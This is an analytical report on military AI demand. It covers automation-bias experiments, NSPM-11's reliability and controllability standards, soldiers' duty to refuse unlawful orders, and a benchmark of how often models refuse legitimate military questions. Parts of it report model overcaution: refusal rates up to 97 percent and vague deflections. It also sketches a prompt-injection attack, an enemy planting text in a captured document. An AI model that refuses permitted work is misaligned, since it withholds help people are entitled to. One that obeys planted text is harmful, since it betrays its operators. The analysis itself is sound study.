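Ratings are weak evidence of what people do when a machine contradicts them. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how people respond to such advice, using 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

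People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20 percent of the time. The figure peaked at 25 percent for those who knew a little more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. These figures are weaker evidence of automation bias than they appear, because they include people who switched to the right answer. The 16 percent figure also rests on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

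They justified using the public partly by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this job in reality, and that there was no reason to expect them to do it differently from the public. That assumption now looks doubtful. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university.

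In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the rounds with AI advice, good or bad, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. When the advice was wrong, the adjusted estimates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for the public. Yet the cadets scored slightly higher than the public on a general measure of trust in AI. They changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Officers who thought this way would want to see a supplier's test results.

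Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. They read this as a sign that the cadets' training had not reduced algorithm aversion, the habit of dismissing a machine's advice even when it is good. The figure is difficult to interpret because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the person's first answer, although they describe filtering for advice that contradicted it. The 702 participants had five easier rounds each, and about 45 percent of those rounds came with AI advice, which gives roughly 1,580 trials before any filtering. Kahn and colleagues count 1,592. If trials with agreeing advice were included, a cadet who was right from the start and kept the answer would count as having rejected good advice.

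The comparison between cadets and the public has other weaknesses. In practice rounds, the public identified 52 percent of aircraft correctly, hardly better than a coin toss, while the cadets identified 77 percent. People who are guessing have good reason to take advice, though the gap in following bad advice remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores. The two surveys were also three years apart, and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

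Defense One (2026) reports that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressure of battle would make military people more inclined to trust faulty outputs. A seven-second timer in a survey taken for course bonus points is a weak substitute for battle. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado, by contrast, believed a missile was coming at them. Little is known so far about how much trained officers rely on AI under that kind of pressure.

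### Anecdotes from GenAI.mil

Evidence about the commercial models that Pentagon staff now use is even thinner. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes officials who spoke anonymously at a defence industry conference in September about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for using such models on unclassified work. These anecdotes can't show what most users think.

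One official used the portal whenever possible and had forbidden staff to bring in any product they hadn't run through AI at least once, partly to force them to learn. An order like that raises usage whether or not staff think the output is good, much as the Australian commander's order did in 2017.

Another official paid for Anthropic's model Claude at home and claimed to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. On GenAI.mil, this person couldn't build agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) or connect the model to an inbox. A photograph with the same article shows the portal's task force training sailors to build agents in July, so access may vary between offices. As with the Australians' software, the complaint was about what the model could connect to, not about refusals.

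Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that users of Maven, a system that helps commanders find and select targets, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found xAI's Grok "way faster than both". Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so his account is weak evidence of what users think. It is better evidence that Michael himself considers speed worth praising in a model.

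### Oversight, speed and who decides

Other leaders have pressed for faster or readier use of machines. The Washington Times (2024) reported that Craig Martell, then the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in February 2024 that keeping a human in the loop for every autonomous decision was no longer possible, but that someone would always be accountable. General David Berger, when he led the Marine Corps, said that squad leaders would have to trust their machines as they trust their Marines, according to Humr, a Marine officer who studies trust in AI.

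Officers and soldiers have practical reasons to use AI. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which an Army corps using Maven needed twenty people to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, Maven reportedly got information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

The officers in Lushenko's experiment preferred shared control. But the Australians also wanted faster operations, and the Americans gave their strongest support to tactical AI under machine oversight, so a simple contrast between officers who want oversight and leaders who want speed doesn't hold. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security website, nearly reverses that contrast. It argues that if Pentagon lawyers and political appointees define trust, they will build it around explanations and human involvement, largely so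 that somebody can take the blame when things go wrong. Lushenko's officers don't fit that account well, because they wanted human involvement as well as precision. They were mostly mid-career officers at a college, though, and infantry soldiers might answer differently.

Leaders may override the preference for shared control even if they agree with it, because a person can't share control of a distant machine without a link to it. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to assume that most future operations will take place where connections are poor or absent.

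It is also uncertain how much service culture shapes these attitudes. Humr describes student research in which a group of Marine officers saw their service as mostly hierarchical and wanted it to be more flexible. He also describes a study in which hierarchy held back the adoption of technology in one Navy command. Both studies were small, and Humr treats the link between hierarchy and distrust of AI as a hypothesis. Lushenko's main results pool data from the Army and Naval War Colleges, so they don't test that hypothesis.

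For now, the formal demand seems to reflect the priorities of senior leaders more than those of the surveyed officers. The January 2026 order on "any lawful use" came from the defence secretary, as one would expect from Posen's theory. Officers have more influence once a system arrives, because they can check its output, follow it blindly, or use it to brief the commander and then do the work another way. The war college students may have more say over requirements when some of them become generals, but the systems will be different by then.

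## Which properties do defence ministries now put in writing?

Official documents are better evidence of demand than survey ratings in one respect, because a supplier can ignore officers' survey answers but must meet its customer's written requirements. They are also worse evidence in some ways, since lawyers, diplomats and political appointees write most of them, partly for outsiders to read, and a ministry can publish a strict rule and then underfund the office that enforces it. The American documents are the most detailed, and their emphasis has changed considerably since 2020.

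### From ethical principles to "objectivity"

The US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI in February 2020 and reproduces them in Directive 3000.09, its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The first, "responsible", applies to staff, who must use appropriate judgment and care and answer for the AI they use. "Equitable" means taking steps to minimize unintended bias. "Traceable" means that the relevant people understand the system and can audit it. "Reliable" means that the system has "explicit, well-defined uses" and passes tests within those uses throughout its life. "Governable" means that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off.

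The reliability principle suits a missile-warning computer much better than a chatbot. The general-purpose models on GenAI.mil have no defined set of uses to test them for, so a department that applied the principle literally would have to approve each use separately.

By contrast, Hegseth's AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 called for "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force", as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports, and redefined responsible AI. The phrase had mostly meant testing, limiting bias and keeping people accountable under the 2020 principles, but in the memo it means models without ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, bought on terms that allow any lawful use. Hegseth gave the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer 90 days to set benchmarks for model "objectivity", which would become a primary purchasing criterion. He also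 told the department to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment.

Objectivity in this sense combines at least two properties that need separate tests. Factual accuracy is easier to test, because a tester can ask questions with known answers, such as the range of a missile. To test political even-handedness, the tester could ask the same question twice with the parties or countries swapped and compare the answers. A model could do well on both tests and still be dangerous if it tells a general that a weak plan is sound. This habit of flattering the user, which researchers call sycophancy, has nothing to do with ideology, so a benchmark built to find ideology could easily miss it. Many of the questions that matter most to a headquarters, such as whether a rival will back down, also have no agreed answer to score against.

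The demand for objectivity looks civilian in origin. A presidential order of July 2025 had already directed federal agencies to buy language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The Australian officers complained about bandwidth, and the officers in Lushenko's experiments cared most about civilian deaths and precision. Researchers didn't ask either group about ideological bias, so officers may dislike it too. But if Posen is right about where such demands come from, objectivity is the item on the Pentagon's list most likely to disappear or change meaning under another government.

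### What the weapons directive makes people test

The central rule of Directive 3000.09 is that a weapon's design must let the people in charge apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", so the level can differ between a ship's gun shooting at incoming missiles and a drone hunting trucks near a village.

The Pentagon's policy does not require a "human in the loop", meaning that a person approves every attack, though people often misread it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* gives the example of a colonel who headed capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's counter-drone office and wrongly said in 2021 that existing policy gave the military no authority to take the human out of the loop. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose theory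 of diffusion predicts that old bureaucracies resist reorganization, was a Pentagon official when the 2023 version of the policy came out. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

The colonel's mistake is evidence about culture. If the officer in charge of requirements believes that a person must approve each shot, the office will probably ask for weapons that work that way, whatever the directive permits.

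The testing rules are more definite. A weapon must go through realistic trials against opponents who adapt to it, and testers must look for behaviour that nobody anticipated. If it contains AI, they must also confirm that its autonomy can be rapidly reprogrammed with new data. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, tests must show that this reprogramming can correct bad behaviour in time. Later changes require more testing to make sure that the critical safety features still work. The deputy secretary can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the waiver clause doesn't mention the testing rules.

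The directive treats a weapon as moving between "operating states". A missile battery might have states for searching, tracking, standing by and being ready to fire, and engineers can chart the transitions between them in a matrix. A new state needs its own tests, and a change to the matrix may mean retesting the whole system. Someone working through such a matrix might well have noticed the danger of readying a Patriot launcher in automatic mode, which led a battery to shoot down an American jet in 2003.

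A language model has too many possible states to test them all. Its behaviour depends on all the text it is given, so testers can only check a sample. The directive also doesn't cover most chatbots. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* calls the directive necessary but insufficient in scope and depth, given recent progress in AI. Even for weapons, the 2023 text left officials to work out "concrete, testable requirements" for the ethical principles, which the Pentagon had adopted three years earlier.

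### The four properties in NSPM-11

President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers much more than the directive. It applies to all AI, including chatbots, that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies adopt. All of it must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum's definitions of these terms are short enough to compare directly with what a tester could do with them.

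| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What a tester could measure | What that would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | How many summaries of field reports invent or omit a unit | Errors in jobs for which nobody wrote a requirement |
| Robustness | Maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions | How far accuracy falls when reports are garbled, contradictory or faked | Conditions that no tester thought of |
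| Steerability | The ability to shape a system's internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | How often the model adopts a new objective, and how long it keeps to it | Whether the person steering had any right to |
| Controllability | The ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action | How many planted faults supervisors catch, and how fast they correct them | Faults that look like normal output |

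Patriot shows why reliability and robustness need separate tests. Its automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but testing it under those conditions would have provided little evidence of how it would perform in the crowded skies of 2003. The definition of robustness requires "a level of performance" without specifying the level, so the buyer has to set a minimum. Otherwise, a model that is equally mediocre everywhere would qualify.

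Steerability is the official term closest to configurability, and the hardest of the four to interpret. "Internal behavior" could mean how the model acts, in which case an officer who rewrites the standing instructions is steering it. It could also refer to changing the model itself, by retraining it or by adjusting the signals inside it as it runs, which some researchers also call steering. These changes require specialists and access to the model's inner workings, which a supplier may not give.

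Controllability resembles the old "governable" principle but requires more, because it includes monitoring outcomes. A dashboard showing normal operation would not be enough if nobody knew what the system had hit. Controllability also includes corrective action, which takes time that Patriot crews barely had.

NSPM-11 omits two older demands. It doesn't require that anyone understand how a system reached its answer, or that humans exercise judgment over the use of force. It mentions "appropriate human oversight" only once, when it accuses competitors of neglecting it. It does keep commanders and agency heads accountable, at every level of command, for free speech, privacy and civil liberties. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that NSPM-11 kept such language from the Biden-era memorandum it replaced but dropped layers of review before deployment.

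Critics disagree about the value of the memorandum's wording. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights. CFR's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls the four-part standard precise and notes that it makes assurance a contract term, whereas the Biden administration relied on voluntary testing through a civilian standards body. But the article says the memorandum leaves open who decides which uses are lawful. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the memorandum speeds up adoption while ensuring responsible use and preserving clear lines of accountability, but this answers EPIC's criticism only if someone checks that it happens.

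NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods, and it called for an AI test range if Congress provided the money. The 2026 defence act separately ordered a standard assessment framework for the models the Pentagon already uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Pass marks from either would be much better evidence of what the Pentagon demands than four definitions, because they would show how much unreliability it will tolerate. They may never become public, since the memorandum requires publication only "where appropriate".

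### An overdue directive and a stalled bill

NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update Directive 3000.09. No new version seems to have been made public by early December, so outsiders can't tell what it changes. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or finished a text it hasn't released, and the delay alone is not evidence that the rules have been loosened. The president's instructions do suggest a direction, since they require the update to respect the chain of command and to fit the memorandum's policy section, which never mentions human judgment over force. The Pentagon could keep or drop the directive's central rule, which requires such judgment, without contradicting those instructions. It must also review the directive every year from now on.

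Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected to the timetable in June. In a letter to Hegseth, described in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked how the Pentagon would prevent a "compressed" rewrite from causing unintended harm to Americans and their allies. He also told NOTUS that taking people out of the decision would make it easier to kill, and so easier to go to war.

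A defence official replied through the same outlet that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that responsibility lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". If the first claim is meant to describe the directive, it repeats the colonel's error, because the directive sets out how to approve weapons that attack without further human input. The second claim is about who is to blame after an accident, but Gallego had asked how to avoid one.

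Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, made a better case for moving fast, arguing that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. Horowitz, now out of government, was not very worried about the rewrite and trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys. The Army's record with Patriot's automatic mode suggests he trusted it a little too much. Horowitz did want Congress to require by law that a human decide whether to use force.

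A change to targeting doctrine, the military's guidance on choosing what to attack, may matter sooner. In June 2026 Bloomberg obtained internal documents on a revision, according to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), whose headline says the Pentagon will entrust AI with choosing targets in future wars. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) describes a milder change. Under current rules, a person initiates an action. The revised doctrine describes a possible move to systems in which AI initiates it under human control, and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress could force the military to use fully autonomous systems. A spokesperson for the Joint Staff said the revision resulted from several years of study.

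Both outlets are Russian, and Sputnik is state-owned, so their framing deserves suspicion. According to Sputnik, the doctrine describes a possible future and gives no new permission. It also departs less from existing policy than the headline implies, because the directive already exempts some supervised weapons from senior review when they defend bases and ships. The new element would be planning for AI to start attacks more generally, with a person supervising.

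Congress has tried to settle the matter by law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put a set of rules on autonomous weapons and military AI into its draft of the 2027 defence bill. Arms Control Today reports that the draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and then lists what systems must provide:

- supervision by human operators, and a way to intervene or end an attack
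- a fail-safe that allows manual control
- enough monitoring data for the people in charge
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target

The draft would also write the directive's review process into law, create a database of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from making any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though not from helping to pick nuclear targets. It also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. NOTUS fairly objects that the text never explains what human judgment would look like. The list specifies the equipment a person needs to make a judgment, but not how much time they must have or what they must look at, so an operator who approves a target after 20 seconds could satisfy it.

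Record-keeping may be the most useful item. Early in the war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labelled as a military site, reportedly because the data were out of date. A model that read those data correctly would have been reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but the school would still have been on the target list. Records of where each target came from wouldn't prevent the first such mistake, but they would help investigators find the outdated entry and look for others.

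None of this appears to be law yet. The House passed its version of the bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July, and House leaders arranged to attach a disputed voter-ID measure to it. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate version the week before, over the war in Iran rather than over AI. By mid-September, according to the watchdog group POGO, the two chambers were about to negotiate a common text, and the Senate side might use the committee's draft. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that business was still lobbying both committees in October. No final text seems to have come out by early December, so the AI provisions remain unsettled.

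The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to establish that these weapons work against a thinking enemy, but the Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The cut suggests that the department does not put reliability above everything else.

### Britain and NATO

The UK Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, in November 2024 as an internal rulebook that tells project teams how to apply five principles the ministry had announced in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, mitigation of bias and harm, and reliability. The reliability principle requires systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure, and the ministry must keep reviewing the limits of acceptable performance as a system learns or moves to a new setting. JSP 936 also requires the main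 parts of the ministry to appoint senior officers to answer for responsible AI. For weapons, British policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in selecting and attacking targets, which leaves about as much room for interpretation as the American phrase.

NATO's defence ministers agreed six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021: lawfulness; responsibility and accountability; explainability and traceability; reliability; governability; and bias mitigation. The wording on reliability and governability closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 text, including the references to well-defined uses and the option of deactivating a system that misbehaves. This similarity fits Farrell and Terriff's account of armed forces imitating those they admire. It also fits a more practical explanation, that allies who have to operate together save trouble by agreeing on wording, and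 that thirty governments agree most easily on wording that already exists.

| Property | US principles, 2020 | Directive 3000.09, 2023 | January memo and NSPM-11, 2026 | British principles | NATO principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Tested within defined uses | Realistic tests, repeated after changes | Required | Required, with regular review | Tested within defined uses |
| Robustness | Not named | Required | Required | Part of reliability | Part of reliability |
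| Ability to stop or correct | Switching off faulty systems | Clear controls for the operator | Controllability | Defined means of human control | Switching off faulty systems |
| Ability to reconfigure | Not named | Fast reprogramming | Steerability | Not named | Not named |
| Obedience | Not named | Attacks consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions | Respect for the chain of command | Not named | Not named |
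| Human role | Judgment and responsibility | Judgment over the use of force | Accountability of commanders | Responsibility and control | Judgment and responsibility |
| Explanation | Traceable | Auditable and explainable | Not named | Understanding | Explainability and traceability |
| Bias | Minimize unintended bias | As in the 2020 principles | Objectivity, no ideological bias | Mitigate bias and harm | Minimize unintended bias |

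Reliability is the only property that appears explicitly in every column, so it is the safest prediction of what a defence ministry will ask for. Unlike the others, the 2026 American documents promote steerability and don't mention explanation. The allies wrote their principles before the new American line appeared, so these differences don't show that they have rejected it. The test of imitation will be whether the next British or NATO revision demands steerable or "objective" models.

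All of these documents also apply across whole ministries or alliances, so they can't be used to test Kier's claim that each service would want something different. Testing it would require the instructions that individual services write for their own models.

### Steerable by whom?

Almost none of these texts explicitly demands obedience, even though military organizations depend on it. The American texts address it through the chain of command. NSPM-11 defines this as a "properly designated succession of individuals" exercising authority to accomplish a lawful objective, and calls for AI systems that respect it. It doesn't explain what that would mean for software, and different interpretations would lead to different products. A model could respect the chain of command by following its user's orders, by checking that the user has the rank to give them, or by declining to bypass a headquarters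 that ought to approve.

The documents also don't settle whether a model should follow the letter of an order or its purpose. CFR interprets "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent, but the definition in NSPM-11 refers only to "a given set of objectives" and doesn't mention a commander. Directive 3000.09 comes closer by defining an unintended engagement as the use of force against anything that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including collateral damage beyond the commander's intent. In that definition, intent limits what the weapon may hit but doesn't allow the weapon to improvise. The directive also seems to assume that the commander and the operator always intend the same thing.

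The more serious gap is that making a system easy to steer also makes it easy for the wrong person to steer. Someone might steal a login, or a bored or angry insider might rewrite the standing instructions. An enemy might plant a sentence in a document it expects American forces to capture, telling any AI that reads the document to leave a certain bridge out of its summary. Language models are vulnerable to this last attack, known as prompt injection, because they receive both orders and evidence as text.

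NSPM-11 requires security testing and forbids leaving any company or adversary able to disable or secretly alter a system. The directive requires protection against tampering. Officials would presumably say these rules cover planted sentences, but the rules mostly protect the software, which a planted sentence does not change. The old locks on nuclear weapons have a similar weakness because they check the code and not the person entering it. However, that code is hard to guess, while someone who plants an ordinary sentence in a captured document needs no code.

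A better test would measure steerability twice, with instructions from people who have authority and from people who don't. Suppose one model follows 99 percent of genuine orders and 40 percent of forged ones, while another follows 95 percent and 1 percent. The first is more steerable by the definition in NSPM-11, yet almost any commander should prefer the second. But a model that learns to ignore odd instructions in the text it reads may also ignore a genuine change of orders that arrives garbled over a bad radio link. Someone has to decide how many genuine orders a unit can lose in exchange for resisting forged ones, and the published requirements don't specify that number.

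## Should a military AI ever refuse, and how often do models refuse now?

Even a military AI that resists forged orders may receive a genuine order from the right officer that nobody should carry out. Armed forces already require soldiers to obey lawful orders and refuse manifestly unlawful ones, meaning orders that anyone could see are criminal. Language models also refuse requests, some of them very often, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with this rule.

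### What soldiers must refuse

Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, explains that the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law of the US armed forces, punishes disobedience of lawful orders under Articles 90 and 92 but contains no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful one. The Manual for Courts-Martial allows a court to infer that an order to perform a military duty is lawful, and a subordinate who disobeys such an order does so at their own peril. The inference doesn't apply to a "patently illegal" order, such as one to commit a crime.

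The law therefore enforces the duty to refuse mostly after the event. A soldier who commits a crime under orders can plead obedience as a defence, but under Rule 916(d) the defence fails if the soldier knew the order was unlawful or if "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Under Army doctrine, which is stricter than the criminal law, soldiers must disobey unlawful or immoral orders. If they are unsure, they should consult a lawyer or ask the officer who gave the order to clarify it.

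Soldiers in other countries face a similar rule. ABC News (2025) quotes the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that subordinates are criminally responsible if they knew an act was unlawful, or should have known because it was manifestly unlawful. Boccia (2025), in *Can military members refuse orders?*, traces the standard to the Nuremberg trials and says troops need not presume an order lawful if it belongs to the "small subset" that would constitute war crimes.

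Such orders are rare, and courts have had few chances to define them, because prosecutors tend to bring only cases of obvious atrocity. Military law doesn't define an unlawful order either. Maurer gives the example of the 2025 American strikes on boats that allegedly carried drugs. An order to kill the shipwrecked survivors of a strike would be plainly illegal, because they threaten nobody. Most expert commentators concluded that the strikes themselves were illegal too, but a drone operator would find nothing in the manual's account of lawful orders that called for refusing the original strike. Ghiotto (2025) finds the same problem with presidential orders. A president can attach a legal justification to an outrageous order, and service members lack the tools to judge whether the justification is sound.

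Troops can also know they have a duty to refuse unlawful orders and still say they would obey one. UMass Amherst's Human Security Lab polled 818 active-duty American troops, and 80 percent understood their duty to uphold the Constitution and humanitarian law even against orders (UMass Amherst, 2025). Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order" (Asia Times, *When US troops refuse illegal commands*, 2025). Yet among troops whose first question was about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey the order (Minnesota Lawyer, 2025). Those who had already answered questions about manifestly unlawful orders were much more likely to refuse. A reminder that shooting civilians violates international law raised willingness to disobey by eight percentage points. Survey answers are not conduct, but these suggest that human refusal depends quite heavily on how an order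 is framed, a weakness people usually associate with language models.

Military culture also places limits on obedience. Maurer cites a survey of more than 700 American paratroopers in the late 1970s. Those most committed to the military as an organization were the most likely to favour obeying legal orders, even immoral ones, but they did not favour obeying definitely illegal orders, such as orders to take part in war crimes. Enlisted troops swear to obey the president and superior officers, but the officers' oath omits this promise. A retired general whom Maurer quotes considers the omission deliberate, because officers are supposed to judge whether an order is legal before passing it on. An armed force that wanted AI to behave like its own members would therefore have to decide which members the AI should resemble.

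### What models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public measurements of refusal in military work. The researchers all work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes language models for the armed forces and so has an interest in the results. US Army veterans, chiefly one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote 221 questions without help from AI. They tried to write realistic questions that soldiers would commonly ask but that a model might treat as unsafe. The researchers then tested 31 public models and three military ones on these questions.

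A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it found one, a second model classified the reply as a refusal for safety or policy reasons, a deflection (a vague reply or a change of subject) or an admission that the tested model lacked the information. The researchers counted blank replies separately.

| Model | Answered | Deflected | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 6.2% | 25.8% |
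| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 58.1% | 0.3% | 41.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 6.5% | 33.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 3.0% | 54.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 12.8% | 45.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 16.6% | 0.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 87.3% |
| MiniMax M2 | 8.7% | 21.3% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 0.6% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 0.8% | 97.3% |

Refusal rates vary widely among models that do similar jobs. DeepSeek R1 answered most often, but it comes from a Chinese company and the Pentagon is very unlikely to buy it. Grok refused twice as often when it wrote out intermediate reasoning steps before replying. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned nothing for 12.8 percent of the questions, probably because a separate filter blocked the exchange.

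EdgeRunner's three models answered between 3.0 and 69.5 percent of the test prompts. The model that answered the fewest had been tuned for military tasks, yet it refused almost exactly as often as the general-purpose model it was built from, so military training alone doesn't make a model more likely to answer. Developers can reduce refusals, but in the company's tests, large reductions also made a model worse at other tasks.

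The veterans picked questions likely to provoke a refusal, so these figures don't describe everyday use. Routine requests, such as one for a packing list, will seldom be refused. The rates also depend on the questions. On a second set of 1,500 variations that other models generated from the veterans' originals, GPT-5.2 answered 15.9 percent, compared with 4.2 percent of the originals, and DeepSeek R1 answered 86.7 percent. The models ranked in much the same order on both sets, so the ranking is more reliable than any single percentage. The researchers mostly used ordinary commercial services, and a military customer might get different settings. Suppliers have also released newer models since then.

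A reply counted as an answer if it contained none of the telltale phrases, even if it was wrong or useless. The veterans' questions remain private, so outsiders can't judge for themselves whether all of them are legitimate.

A larger limitation is that the test has no unlawful requests, so it can't measure how often models rightly refuse. A model that would answer any request, even one for help with a massacre, would get a perfect score. The benchmark measures only how often models wrongly refuse, assuming the veterans judged their questions correctly.

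It also measures something different from a soldier's refusal. The duty to disobey concerns acts, and whether an act is lawful depends on who orders it, against whom and why. A model that declines to explain how insurgents plan an ambush is reacting to the topic. The same explanation could help a platoon leader protect a convoy, and no military lawyer would object to it. Much of what the veterans encountered was therefore closer to withholding information because of its subject than to refusing an order to shoot prisoners.

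Deflections deserve more attention than their low rates suggest. Talking Points Memo's *Majority of US Troops Surveyed Say They're Aware of Their Duty* reports that some of the American troops polled would resist an illegal order indirectly, by asking questions, creating a diversion or "becoming violently ill". It also cites research by the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found that people who refuse such orders are most effective when they do it openly. The argument for openness is even stronger with a machine, because an officer who gets a vague summary instead of a flat refusal may take it for the best available and plan an operation around it, not knowing to look elsewhere.

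### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent of the veterans' questions. A document that the Pentagon released in a lawsuit suggests that someone there wanted OpenAI to supply models that refused less. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, listed the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models" as a deliverable and defined them as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". The contract expanded one of the agreements, worth up to $200 million each, that four AI companies had signed in July 2025 (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

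Whether OpenAI ever accepted the clause is in dispute. The Intercept had requested only final contracts under the Freedom of Information Act, and nothing it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003 that day. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the executed contract. The lawyer withdrew that confirmation hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, and within days said that this version was not final.

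OpenAI denies agreeing. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, and that OpenAI had rejected the language and the Pentagon had removed it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The contract update of 27 February, which covers classified networks, has a section under the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out all of that section's text. The Pentagon promised to provide the correct version of P00003 but gave no date. The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright, which is a reason to read its framing with some care, though the documents it quotes came from the government.

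Publishing the executed P00003 would settle whether the clause survived. That matters less for understanding what the military wants from AI, because OpenAI, in its denial, attributed the wording to the Pentagon. Someone there drafted a demand for fewer refusals and tried to put it in a contract. This is better evidence of demand than a minister's speech, though one draft clause can't show how many officials shared the wish or how hard they pressed it. OpenAI also seems to have had some room to say no. *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that ChatGPT went onto GenAI.mil in February with its standard guardrails, while Google and xAI had removed some restrictions from their models.

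The clause doesn't specify which refusals it covers. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that it probably meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean a model that answers the veterans' questions but still refuses to help with a massacre. A contract can't distinguish between these two products if it counts all refusals together.

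### Ten unlawful requests in ten thousand

A hypothetical example shows why a commander and a military lawyer can disagree about whether the same model works. Suppose a headquarters sends a model 10,000 requests in a month, of which 10 are unlawful. The model refuses 5 percent of the lawful requests and 90 percent of the unlawful ones. It therefore refuses about 500 lawful requests and 9 unlawful ones, and carries out the remaining unlawful request.

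The commander concludes that the model is faulty because 98 percent of its 509 refusals were mistakes, while the lawyer calls it a safeguard because it stopped nine of the ten requests that could have put someone on trial. Both figures are correct. Unlawful requests are so rare that even with a small error rate on lawful ones, mistaken refusals far outnumber correct ones. For at least half of its refusals to be correct, this model could wrongly refuse no more than about one in 1,100 lawful requests.

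This arithmetic also gives a practical reason for the law to let soldiers presume that orders are lawful. A private who challenged every order that looked slightly odd would nearly always be wrong. The exception for manifestly unlawful orders limits refusal to cases where the soldier is unlikely to be mistaken.

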